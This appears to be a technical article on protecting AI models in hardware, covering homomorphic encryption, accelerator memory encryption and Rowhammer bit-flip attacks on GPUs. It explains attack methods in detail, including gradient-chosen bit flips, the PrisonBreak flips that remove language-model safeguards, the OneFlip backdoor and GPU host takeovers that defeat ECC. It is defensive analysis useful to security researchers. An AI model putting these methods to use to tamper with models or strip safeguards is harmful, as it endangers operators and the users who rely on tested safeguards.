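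A simplified version shows how this is possible. The user picks a secret number, say 1,009, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it. The value 5 becomes 5 + 3 × 1,009 = 3,032, and 7 becomes 7 + 2 × 1,009 = 2,025. The server adds the two hidden numbers and gets 5,057, or multiplies them and gets 6,139,800. The user divides each result by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 12 for the sum and 35 for the product, the same as adding and multiplying 5 and 7 directly. This version would be easy to break, and real schemes use far more complicated mathematics.

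Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, but they also use functions such as softmax. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation …*, explain that these functions must be replaced with polynomials that approximate them. A wider range of possible inputs requires a polynomial with more terms, so a few extreme values slow the whole computation. In CKKS, the scheme they use, an encrypted number can also go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it without decrypting it. This step, called bootstrapping, is the slowest part.

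In the skin classifier example, this would protect the hospital's photographs from the cloud company. A probe over the server's chip should also reveal nothing useful, because the key never leaves the hospital, but Fan and colleagues exclude side channels from their guarantee. The start-up's weights remain unencrypted on the server. The guarantee also holds only if the server runs the model correctly, so it doesn't protect the answer from tampering.

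The main obstacle is that encrypted models run slowly. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes a compiler that Kun and others at Google are developing to convert ordinary models into encrypted ones. A small fraud detector took 2 seconds on one CPU thread instead of 0.5 milliseconds, a 4,000-fold slowdown. On a GPU, a recommendation model took about 50 times as long as its unencrypted version did on a CPU. Encrypted language models are much slower, but they are improving quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length. The table gives Kun's figures for small models and figures from *TurboFHE* for language models.

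| Encrypted model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | One CPU thread | 2 seconds |
| Recommendation model | One CPU thread | 5 minutes |
| Recommendation model | One GPU | About 0.5 seconds |
| BERT-Base, a small language model | One H100 | 15.0 seconds |
| BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.9 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

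The Llama times cover only reading the prompt. Generating each further token of the answer takes more time, and according to Kun, the systems he knows of must send every token back to the user's device for decryption before continuing.

Faster chips will help. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* reports that in March 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a dedicated chip that does such calculations about 5,000 times as fast as Intel's best CPUs. Storage is also a problem, because each user has to give the server a set of special keys, which takes up about 40 GiB for Kun's largest examples and hundreds of GiB for language models. At 40 GiB each, a million users would need more than 2,000 hard drives of 20 TB. Kun estimates 512, about a quarter of what his figures imply.

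Kun therefore looks for uses that have small models and few users and don't need fast results, such as a manufacturer diagnosing a factory's machines without learning what the factory produces. For large consumer services, companies currently rely on isolated hardware instead. Google designed its version, Private AI Compute, to prevent even Google from seeing users' data.

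## Encrypting an accelerator's memory

Homomorphic encryption is slow because the server never decrypts the data it works on. An accelerator can run at almost full speed if it decrypts data on the chip and encrypts only what it sends to off-chip memory. This protects weights and activations from anyone who can reach the memory but not the inside of the chip. CPUs have offered such protection for years, but it slows them considerably. Accelerators have much less overhead because a chip that follows a fixed schedule can compute most of the bookkeeping data that a CPU has to store.

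### What the memory gives away

The simplest attack is to read the memory's contents. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. After the power goes off, most charges last for a few seconds, and for much longer if the memory is cold. In a cold-boot attack, someone cuts the power, quickly restarts the machine with their own software or moves the memory to another machine, and copies what is left. Some bits will have decayed by then, but a network tolerates small errors in its weights. *SecureLoop* names both cold-boot attacks and probing the memory's wires as ways to steal models and training data.

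Encryption makes the stolen contents useless, but the chip still has to send the memory a readable address for every read and write. These addresses reveal the model's structure. Because one layer's output is the next layer's input, the chip writes a layer's results to one region of memory and soon reads them back, which shows where the next layer begins. Regions that the chip only reads contain weights. The number of addresses in a region gives its size, and the time between the start of one layer and the start of the next indicates how much computation the first layer needs.

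Suppose every value takes one byte, and an attacker sees a layer read 200,704 bytes of activations and 36,864 bytes of weights, then write 200,704 bytes. If the layer is a convolution that keeps the image's size and number of channels the same, then

(image width)² × channels = 200,704

(kernel width)² × channels² = 36,864

Only four combinations of whole numbers fit. One is a standard layer, with an image 56 pixels wide, 64 channels and a 3-by-3 kernel. The other three need kernels at least 12 pixels wide, which are rare. Before designing GuardNN, Hua and colleagues had used memory traffic and timing to infer the structure of networks on an accelerator with encrypted weights. In GuardNN, they treated the structure as public and protected everything else.

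### Pads, tags and versions

GuardNN and its sister design, which Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, describe, both encrypt memory in counter mode. The chip uses the AES cipher to turn an address and a version number into a random-looking string of bits called a pad. It then combines the pad with the data:

stored data = data ⊕ AES(key; address, version)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same. If a weight is 77 (binary 01001101) and its pad is 10011100, the memory holds 11010001. Applying the same pad again gives back 01001101. The pad doesn't depend on the data, so the chip can compute it while the data are still on their way from memory, and most of the time that AES takes adds no delay.

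Counter mode by itself doesn't prevent tampering. Flipping a stored bit flips the same bit of the decrypted value, so an attacker could reverse the sign of a floating-point weight without knowing the weight. The chip therefore also stores an authentication tag for each block of data, which it computes with a second secret key:

tag = hash(key; stored data, address, version)

When the chip reads the block, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch shows that someone has changed the data, whether with a probe or by Rowhammer. Because the tag also covers the address, the chip can detect when an attacker moves a valid block to another address.

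The version number guards against replay, in which an attacker saves a block with its tag and puts both back after the chip has written something newer. In the skin classifier, an attacker could replay the activations from an earlier patient's photograph, and the current patient would get the earlier patient's diagnosis. The old tag was correct when the chip wrote it, so the chip can tell that it is out of date only from the version. If the chip expects version 8 and the tag belongs to version 7, the check fails.

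### Why a CPU has to store its version numbers

The chip needs the current version number of each block it reads. A CPU runs programs that may write to any address at any time, so one block may be on its third version while its neighbour is on its five-thousandth. These numbers are unpredictable and there are too many to fit on the chip, so the CPU stores them in memory. Intel's SGX uses a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to the space needed.

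An attacker who can replay a block can replay its version number too. CPUs prevent this with a Merkle tree, in which each group of version numbers has a tag, each group of tags has another tag, and so on up to a single root on the chip. With eight entries in each group, 8 GiB of memory needs eight levels of the tree in DRAM below the root, so a single read may require eight more. A cache of recently checked entries helps, but a neural network reads through so much data that the entries it needs are often no longer in the cache.

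In simulations by Hua and colleagues, this kind of protection increased memory traffic during inference by 36.1% on average. Most of the increase came from version numbers and their tree rather than the tags on the data.

### Deriving version numbers from the schedule

An accelerator usually writes all of a layer's activations the same number of times, in an order the compiler fixed in advance, so one version number is enough for the whole layer. If the chip writes each layer's output once, the version can combine a count of the inputs so far with the layer's number. The third layer's output for the fifth input then has version (5, 3). When the fourth layer reads those activations, the chip works out the version from its place in the schedule. The next input's activations may go to the same addresses, but their version is (6, 3), so the pads are different.

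Large layers are slightly more complicated because the chip computes them in tiles and may write partial sums to memory before finishing them. If the inputs have version *n*, the chip writes the partial sums as version *n* + 1, reads them back with the same number, adds the rest and writes the result as *n* + 2. The program running on the chip keeps track of the version numbers. For a network with 127 layers, storing one 64-bit number per layer and one for all the weights takes 1 KB. This fits on the chip, where an attacker can't alter it, so the accelerator needs no tree. The numbers don't have to be secret, and an accelerator processing 1,000 inputs a second through 1,000 layers would take about 280,000 years to run out of them.

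The schedule doesn't have to be completely rigid. Reads never change a version, however irregular they are, and writes can happen in any order as long as each address is written only once per version. The KV cache of a language model should fit this rule, because the chip adds each new token's values at fresh addresses. The chip needs a new version only when it reuses the memory for another conversation. A mixture-of-experts model only reads its experts' weights, so unpredictable routing among them causes no difficulty.

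Unlike MGX, which relies on a TEE in the host's CPU, GuardNN can let an untrusted host schedule the work because none of the accelerator's instructions can output unencrypted data. The host also supplies the version numbers for reading activations. If a number is wrong, the chip decrypts the activations into nonsense, but it still encrypts the result for the user before outputting it. Counters on the chip supply the version numbers for writing, because reusing an encryption pad could expose data.

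### Loading a new model

Weights are the easiest data to protect because inference never changes them. A single version number covers all of them until they are replaced. When the operator loads a new model into the same memory, the chip must raise that number or switch to a new key. Otherwise, it would encrypt the old and new weights at each address with the same pad.

Suppose the first model is a published one with the weight 77 from the earlier example, stored as 11010001. A company then loads its private model, which has the weight 90 (01011010) at the same address. With the same pad, this weight is stored as 11000110. An attacker who has recorded both stored values can XOR them, which cancels the pad and leaves 00010111, the XOR of 77 and 90. Because the attacker knows the published weight, they can XOR this result with 77 to get 90. They could do this for every weight without learning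 the key. The old tags would also remain valid, so the attacker could replace parts of the new model with parts of the old one.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of MGX, keeps a model counter in an on-chip register and increments it for each new model. GuardNN has a similar counter. At the start of each user's session, GuardNN also chooses a new memory key and resets all counters to zero, which is safe only because the key is new. On the GuardNN prototype, agreeing on keys with the user took 23.1 milliseconds and importing the weights took 2.2 to 43.3 milliseconds, depending on the network, but these delays matter little because they occur only once per session.

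A service that replaces only part of a model needs more than one counter. For example, it might keep a base model in memory and swap small LoRA additions for different customers. A separate counter for the additions lets the chip leave the base model's weights as they are, instead of encrypting them again at every swap.

### How much data each tag should cover

Deriving the version numbers removes them from memory, but the tags remain. Their total size depends on how much data each one covers:

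tag storage = (size of the weights / block size) × 8 bytes

Protecting 8 GiB of weights with one tag per 64-byte block requires 134 million tags, which take up 1 GiB. The tags take up 128 MiB with 512-byte blocks, as in MGX's example, and 16 MiB with 4 KiB blocks. A CPU with SGX's 64-byte blocks would need another 896 MiB for version numbers, plus space for the tree.

The chip must read a whole block to check any part of it, so larger blocks waste traffic when they don't match the tiles that the chip works on. Lee and colleagues describe a layer that writes its output as three vertical strips, while the next layer reads the same data as four quarters. Suppose the output is a 6 by 6 grid of numbers and each strip, two columns wide, has one tag. The top left quarter spans three columns, so it overlaps two strips, and the chip has to read all 24 numbers in those strips to use nine. The same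 is true of the other quarters, so the next layer reads 96 numbers instead of 36.

With one tag per number, the chip would read no unnecessary numbers but would need nine tags for each quarter. It is better to use one tag per block of three numbers, one column wide and three rows high. Three of these blocks exactly fill a quarter, so the chip reads nine numbers and three tags. The block's shape matters as well as its size, because a horizontal block of three would fit the quarters but cross the boundaries between the strips.

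Convolutions add another difficulty because a kernel at the edge of one tile needs some of the numbers in the next, so neighbouring tiles overlap. If each tile has its own tag, the chip must store the shared numbers twice or read more than it needs. It could instead read a layer's entire output, check it and write new tags to suit the next layer, but this also adds delay and memory traffic.

SecureLoop is a program that searches for a good compromise by varying the size and direction of the blocks together with the order in which the chip does its work. It considers neighbouring layers jointly because a schedule that is slightly slower for one layer may save more in the next. Its schedules were 3% to 33% faster than those that give each tile its own tag, and they cut the extra traffic by 37% to 94%. These results come from a model of the hardware, not a working chip.

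SecureLoop also shows that encryption circuits can be large relative to a small accelerator. Adding three fast encryption engines to Eyeriss, a low-power research chip, would take about 417,000 logic gates, equal to about 35% of the chip's own logic. Smaller engines take less space but may not keep up with the memory, which would make the whole accelerator wait.

### What the protection costs

The best physical evidence comes from GuardNN, which Hua and colleagues built on an FPGA by adding encryption to an existing accelerator. It ran four image-recognition networks at most 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator. Most of the delay came from the three AES engines, and Hua and colleagues estimate that a fourth engine would reduce the maximum slowdown to 1.9%. The prototype encrypts memory but has no tags, so it can't detect tampering, and the FPGA did not support secure attestation.

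The slowdown from encryption and tags together has been measured only in simulation. GuardNN reports an average slowdown of "1.05%" for inference, almost certainly a misprint for 1.05 times, or 5%, because its comparison table lists 1.05 times for one of the networks and its text gives the slowdown from conventional protection as 1.25 times. MGX slowed inference by 3.2% on average. In the same study, which also covered training, conventional protection slowed neural networks by 28%.

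*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated these approaches on models of Google's first TPU and a Samsung phone chip. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extended the design and added energy figures for memory accesses.

| Protection | Block size | Slowdown, TPU | Slowdown, phone chip | Extra memory energy, TPU | Extra memory energy, phone chip |
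|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| SGX-style | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| SeDA and its 2026 extension | Varies | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

The results for MGX with 512-byte blocks are close to those its designers reported, which makes both sets of results more credible. Much of MGX's advantage over the usual 64-byte SGX-style protection comes from its larger blocks. The 2026 paper also reports an 87.6% improvement in energy efficiency. This appears to be the drop in extra energy from 12.9% to 1.6%, so the accelerator's total energy use falls by much less.

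### One tag for a whole layer

SeDA reduces traffic so much because it combines the tags of all the blocks in a layer into one:

layer tag = tag₁ ⊕ tag₂ ⊕ … ⊕ tagₙ

A network with 100 layers then needs only 800 bytes of tags, which can stay on the chip. XOR gives the same result in any order, so the chip can check a layer even if it reads the blocks in a different order than it wrote them. But an attacker could then swap two blocks and scramble the network without changing the layer tag. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address, layer and position in its tag, so a block in the wrong place produces a different tag. XORing the same tag twice also cancels it out, so designers have to make sure the chip still checks any block it reads twice.

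The chip can't complete the check until it has read the whole layer, and by then it has already computed with the data. This is acceptable if the chip releases no output until the check passes and discards the results if it fails. A single tag for all the weights would save even more space, but the chip would detect tampering only at the end of the inference.

SeDA's encryption is less convincing. AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four pads, and a fast accelerator needs several AES engines. Reusing one pad across the block would be unsafe because many activations are zero. Zeros XORed with a pad give the pad itself, so an attacker who recognises them could decrypt the rest of the block. SeDA therefore computes one pad and derives the others by XORing it with AES's round keys, which the cipher generates from its main key.

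Each of these pads looks random by itself, but the difference between the first and second pads is the same in every block, because it is the difference between two round keys. An attacker who knows two pieces of one block, perhaps because both contain only zeros, learns this difference and can apply it to all the other blocks. With 128-bit AES, the difference between two successive round keys is also enough to work out the main key, because each round key follows from the previous one by a simple rule. The 2026 version uses random combinations of round keys, but there are only 1,024 combinations, so the pads remain related. A designer could keep the layer tags and use standard AES engines instead, but the chip would be larger.

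The 2026 version also sets a block's length along each dimension to the greatest common divisor of the lengths of the overlapping and non-overlapping parts of two tiles. In the 6-by-6 example, this gives blocks one column wide and three rows high, the same shape that worked best above.

*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, the newest of these papers, cuts blocks along the tile boundaries of both layers, so that each block lies entirely inside or outside any tile. In one of its examples, the new blocks require 20 data reads and two tag reads, compared with 48 and two for tile-sized blocks and 24 and three for SecureLoop's slices. It also combines the tags of each layer into one. In simulations of three image networks, its method reduced latency by an average of 50.2% compared with SecureLoop's approach, with individual reductions of 21.3%, 48.6% and 80.8%.

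That average is a poor guide to chips in general, because the simulated accelerator has only 168 arithmetic units and an encryption engine so slow that doubling the memory's speed made almost no difference. Avoiding unnecessary encryption helps such a chip far more than one whose engines keep up with the memory. The paper's tests with a 64 KB on-chip buffer show a gain of only 2% to 9% over SecureLoop's approach. The paper doesn't explain why its other figures are larger, but they may refer to the time that protection adds rather than to the total running time. The method also requires the tiles to be known in advance, so supporting language models, which process texts of different lengths, would take further work.

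### What the designs take for granted

All these designs assume that the chip is trustworthy, that the model's structure isn't secret and that nobody measures the chip's power use or radiation.

A user has to trust the manufacturer to give each chip a secret key, keep no copy of the key and add no circuit that leaks it. GuardNN's prototype has 21,800 lines of code that the user has to trust, compared with millions for a CPU-based TEE, so an outside expert could realistically inspect them.

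Xuan and colleagues argue that knowing the model's structure doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key. It doesn't help decrypt the memory, but attacks that recover weights from radiation start from the structure. An attacker could therefore read the structure from the memory traffic and then use a probe to recover the weights. Exposing the structure is harmless only if the design is already published.

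The most serious gap in these designs is that they ignore attackers who measure the chip's power use and radiation. The chip has to decrypt weights before it multiplies them, so memory encryption would not have stopped the researchers who recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards. Encryption may even give attackers an easier target. Hua and colleagues argue that measuring a network's weights is far harder than measuring a small cryptographic key, but their design puts such a key on the chip, and anyone who recovers it can decrypt every weight in memory. The attacker also knows the AES engine's inputs, which correlation analysis requires, because addresses are visible and version numbers are predictable. An accelerator that its owner might attack should therefore have masked AES engines. These engines are much smaller than the multipliers, so masking them adds less circuitry.

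### Hiding the traffic

To keep a model's structure secret, an accelerator has to disguise its memory traffic. It can add dummy reads and writes so that all layers look the same size. If three layers move 1, 2 and 5 MB, padding each to 5 MB raises the total from 8 to 15 MB, an 88% increase. The number of layers would still be visible unless the chip also ran dummy layers. SESAME's fixed traffic patterns slowed inference so much that many owners would probably accept a visible structure instead.

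The choice is harder if the traffic also depends on the user's data. Some accelerators save memory by storing only nonzero activations. When Hua and colleagues tested one such format on ResNet-50, the number of accesses to activations ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million per image. Even when encryption works correctly, this count reveals something about the image. In a mixture-of-experts model, the addresses reveal which experts were chosen, and therefore something about the prompt.

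The general solution is oblivious RAM, which moves data to a new random place after each use so that an observer learns nothing from the addresses. It turns every access into dozens, which is too many for an accelerator that already spends much of its time waiting for memory. It is also unnecessary for a model with a fixed schedule, since only sizes and timing need hiding.

### Memory inside the package

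A designer who trusts the processor's package can leave the HBM inside it unencrypted and avoid adding many encryption engines. Hua and colleagues calculated that 344 small AES engines could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU, adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. The HBM of the TPU 8i is about 250 times as fast as that memory. Encrypting it with the same engines would take about 270 square millimetres, compared with 331 for the entire first TPU, though modern manufacturing would make the engines much smaller.

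Nobody can unplug HBM and carry it to another machine, but someone who restarts the original machine may find the previous contents still in memory unless the firmware wipes them first. Rowhammer can change data in HBM without access to the wires, so HBM still needs a way to detect changes. Data also leave the package when several accelerators share a large model, or when the chip moves part of a KV cache to the host's memory. A design that trusts HBM therefore still needs encryption at the edge of the package.

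### Weights that never leave the memory

Some designs, like the chip whose supply current revealed a brain scan, do part of the arithmetic in or next to the memory. This conflicts with the usual encryption, because the weights would have to be unencrypted in memory to be multiplied there. *SecNDP* (Xiong, Ke and colleagues, 2022) addresses computation near untrusted memory.

The memory can multiply and add encrypted weights with the same arithmetic as in masking, except that one share is in the memory and the other on the chip. Suppose the chip hides a weight of 77 by adding a pad of 200, modulo 256. The memory then holds 21. To multiply the weight by an activation of 3, the memory calculates 21 × 3 = 63. The chip multiplies the pad by 3, which gives 88 modulo 256, and subtracts this from the memory's result. The answer is −25, or 231 modulo 256, which equals 77 × 3. The memory never holds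 the unencrypted weight, and for a long sum it returns one total instead of thousands of weights. But the chip has to do the same multiplications on the pads, so the method reduces memory traffic but not the chip's arithmetic. In this simple form, the memory also receives the activations unencrypted.

Other accelerators keep weights in non-volatile cells, which hold their contents without power, so a small device can start immediately, without loading its model. This also removes the time limit of a cold-boot attack, because a thief can still recover the weights months after someone has thrown the device away. Encrypting the weights would protect them while the device is off, but cells that do the multiplication themselves need the decrypted weights. The device could write decrypted weights into the cells at start-up and erase them at shutdown. However, this loses the fast start, wears out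 cells that tolerate a limited number of writes, and fails if a thief pulls out the battery before the device erases the weights.

A less demanding option is to use a secret key to select some of the weights, store those with the wrong sign, and correct the results during the computation. Someone who read the memory cells would get a network that gives useless answers. But they would still learn the magnitude of every weight, and with some training data they might work out the correct signs.

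## Bit flips in stored weights

An accelerator that keeps authentication tags for its weights can detect when someone has altered them. Ordinary GPUs have no such tags, and an attacker can change data in their memory without permission to write there. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped a single bit in an NVIDIA workstation GPU's memory, and the accuracy of an image classifier with 1,000 categories fell from 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

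### Why the damage lasts

A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later request until the operator reloads the model, because the chip loads the weights once and then only reads them. A service that answers 100 requests a second would use the wrong weight in about 60 million requests a week. Refreshing the DRAM doesn't repair the error, because a refresh restores whatever value is stored. Errors in activations usually spoil only one answer, since the chip overwrites activations with every request, while an error in a KV cache lasts as long as the conversation.

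Bit flips are less likely to do lasting damage during training. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the network's errors. If a flip changes a weight from 0.5 to 0.5625, later steps can move it back. Many training programs also keep a more precise master copy of the weights and make a new 16-bit working copy from it after each step, which erases any flip in the working copy.

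Training can't easily undo a very large error in the master copy. A weight that jumps to 32,768 would take about 33 million steps of 0.001 to return to 0.5. But the engineers would probably notice the sudden rise in the network's errors and go back to a saved version. Inference usually gives no such warning, because nobody knows the right answers in advance.

### Two flips worked out

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, its size is

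2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

The number 0.5 has the exponent 01110, or 14, and a fraction of zero, so its value is 2⁻¹ × 1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the number to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the matching activation is 0.1, the weight's contribution to the sum rises from 0.05 to about 3,277. The other terms then have almost no effect on the sum, and the next layer receives the result.

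The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all trained weights. Flipping it multiplies most of these weights by 65,536 and turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or an invalid number. Other bits matter much less. In weights between about 0.008 and 2, the second exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it divides the weight by 256. This nearly removes the weight, which a network can usually tolerate. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 to 0.5005.

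In an 8-bit signed integer, the top bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. If each integer step represents 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. This is a large error, but no single flip can change a weight by more than 128 steps, so attackers usually need several well-chosen flips to ruin an 8-bit network.

### Finding the damaging bits

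In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits out of its 93 million. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They found the bits with gradients, which training also uses. A weight's gradient says how much the network's error rises or falls when that weight increases slightly. The effect of a flip is then roughly

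change in error ≈ gradient × change in weight

Suppose the weight 5 has a gradient of −0.03, so increasing it by one step would reduce the error by 0.03.

| Bit flipped | New weight | Change in weight | Estimated change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit | −123 | −128 | +3.84 |
| Second bit | 69 | +64 | −1.92 |
| Lowest bit | 4 | −1 | +0.03 |

By this estimate, flipping the top bit does the most damage, while flipping the second would improve the network. One backward pass gives every weight's gradient, so an attacker can rank billions of bits without testing each one. The estimate is unreliable for large changes in a weight because the error rarely changes linearly. The attacker therefore tests the best candidates on a copy of the network and recalculates the gradients after choosing each bit.

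This search requires the weights and some sample inputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a company's private weights would first have to leak.

Random flips do more damage in 16-bit networks. *Terminal Brain Damage*, a 2019 simulation study, found that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a flip in the top exponent bit. Since one bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, about one random flip in 32 would do serious damage. The share could be smaller in practice, because the damaging flips go from 0 to 1 and many memory cells flip only from 1 to 0. An attacker who can cause a hundred random flips in such a model may still do serious damage without using gradients to choose the bits.

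### Language models and hidden changes

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) shows that flipping one carefully chosen bit among a language model's billions of weights can reduce its accuracy on a standard knowledge test to below the level of guessing. This happened in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large values would not have caught it.

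An attacker can also remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2025) flipped between 5 and 25 bits in ten open language models, which then complied with 80% to 98% of harmful requests. They used Rowhammer on a GPU to attack five of the models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model can simply alter their own copy. The attack is more worrying for a company that serves such a model to the public, because its customers would then use a model without the safeguards it was tested with.

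OneFlip, which researchers at George Mason University presented in 2025, hides a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping a single bit. The flip enlarges one weight in the last layer, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that, when added to a picture, strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight. If the pattern raises the neuron's activation from 0.2 to 20, the flip adds 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class, compared with 0.15 in an ordinary picture. The attack worked up to 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by as little as 0.005%, which is too small a drop to notice when testing the classifier on such pictures.

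OneFlip's attacker needs to know the weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, describes an attack on the program that avoids this requirement. A compiler can turn a network into machine code, and a flipped bit in an instruction can change how a whole layer works. The researchers found many places where one flip destroyed a model's accuracy or let them control its answers. Vulnerable bits often lie in the same places in models that share a structure but have different weights, so the attacker needs only the structure, and a leaked structure becomes more useful to an attacker. The study used programs for CPUs, and an accelerator's instructions may have different weak points.

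### From one flip to a broken classifier

All these attacks need a way to flip the bits. Rowhammer does this by reading one row of DRAM thousands of times before the next refresh. Each read slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and together the reads can flip a bit in a weak cell. This became easier as manufacturers packed cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flips took 139,000 accesses in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones.

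The first separate graphics card in which researchers caused such flips was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory. GPUs take about four times as long as CPUs to reach their memory, and they refresh it more often, which leaves less time for an attack. The researchers compensated by having many GPU threads read in parallel. They found eight cells that flipped, in four of the card's memory banks.

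An attacker can't choose where the weak cells are, but can influence which of the victim's data end up there. Lin and colleagues tested four of the flips, two in the top exponent bit and two in fraction bits, on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They shifted each model in memory 50 times, so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. The table gives the results for one exponent flip and one fraction flip.

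| Model | Original accuracy | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The worst of 50 attempts exaggerates the typical effect of a single flip, but not by much. With the more damaging flip, the models had lost an average of 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% after eight. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model. The researchers found no flip that hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, but they expect a longer search would find one.

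### Taking over the whole machine

In April 2026, three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026), used Rowhammer on GPUs to get at other programs' data. All three change the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which part of memory each program can use. One flipped bit in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else, including the page tables themselves. From there, the attacker can reach the host CPU's memory.

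A computer can limit this with an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which parts of the host's memory an attached device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the IOMMU is off. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that this is the default in BIOS settings. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that works even with the IOMMU on, because it also exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver, which the host trusts.

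An attacker with this much control no longer needs an important weight to be stored in a weak memory cell, because privileged software can overwrite the weights directly. It can also change the code that uses them. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the GPUBreach team changed one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library and reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to about zero. The models ran at almost the same speed. Their weights were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

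### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on ECC. The error-correcting code on these cards corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A toy version stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If the memory returns 0001, one copy is probably wrong, so the code reads the bit as 0. If it returns 0011, the code detects an error but can't determine the original bit. If three copies of a 0 flip, the memory returns 0111, which looks like a 1 with a single error, so the code changes the first bit to 1 and reports the error as corrected.

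Real codes need far fewer extra bits but fail in the same way. NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer in *GPUThor* that it adds eight extra bits to every 128 bits of data. This can't be the whole explanation, since a code that repairs every one-bit error and detects every two-bit error in that much data needs at least nine.

The earlier attacks caused so few flips that two in the same block were very unlikely. GPUThor causes many more flips because it hits the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as intensively. The table compares the attacks when ECC is off.

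| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The paper's headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times as many flips comes from comparing its result on the A5000 with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. When the researchers ran GPUHammer on the A5000, GPUThor caused 143 times as many flips. With ECC off, a complete takeover of the host took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer on the A6000 and about a minute with GPUThor.

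Across the four cards, the researchers also found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and two places where three did. ECC can't repair such errors, but the researchers recorded these with ECC off. They could turn it on only for their own A6000. The cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't offer the option, so its other customers couldn't follow NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC either.

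On the A6000 with ECC on, attacks on four banks, or about 1% of the card's memory, caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair and one that it missed. When ECC detects an error it can't repair, the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds before every program on the card stops and the card needs a reset. That is long enough for a prepared attacker to use a corrupted page table. The researchers gained full control of the host this way when the IOMMU was off. With the error that ECC missed, they succeeded even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

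The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) correctly reported that result only for the A6000.

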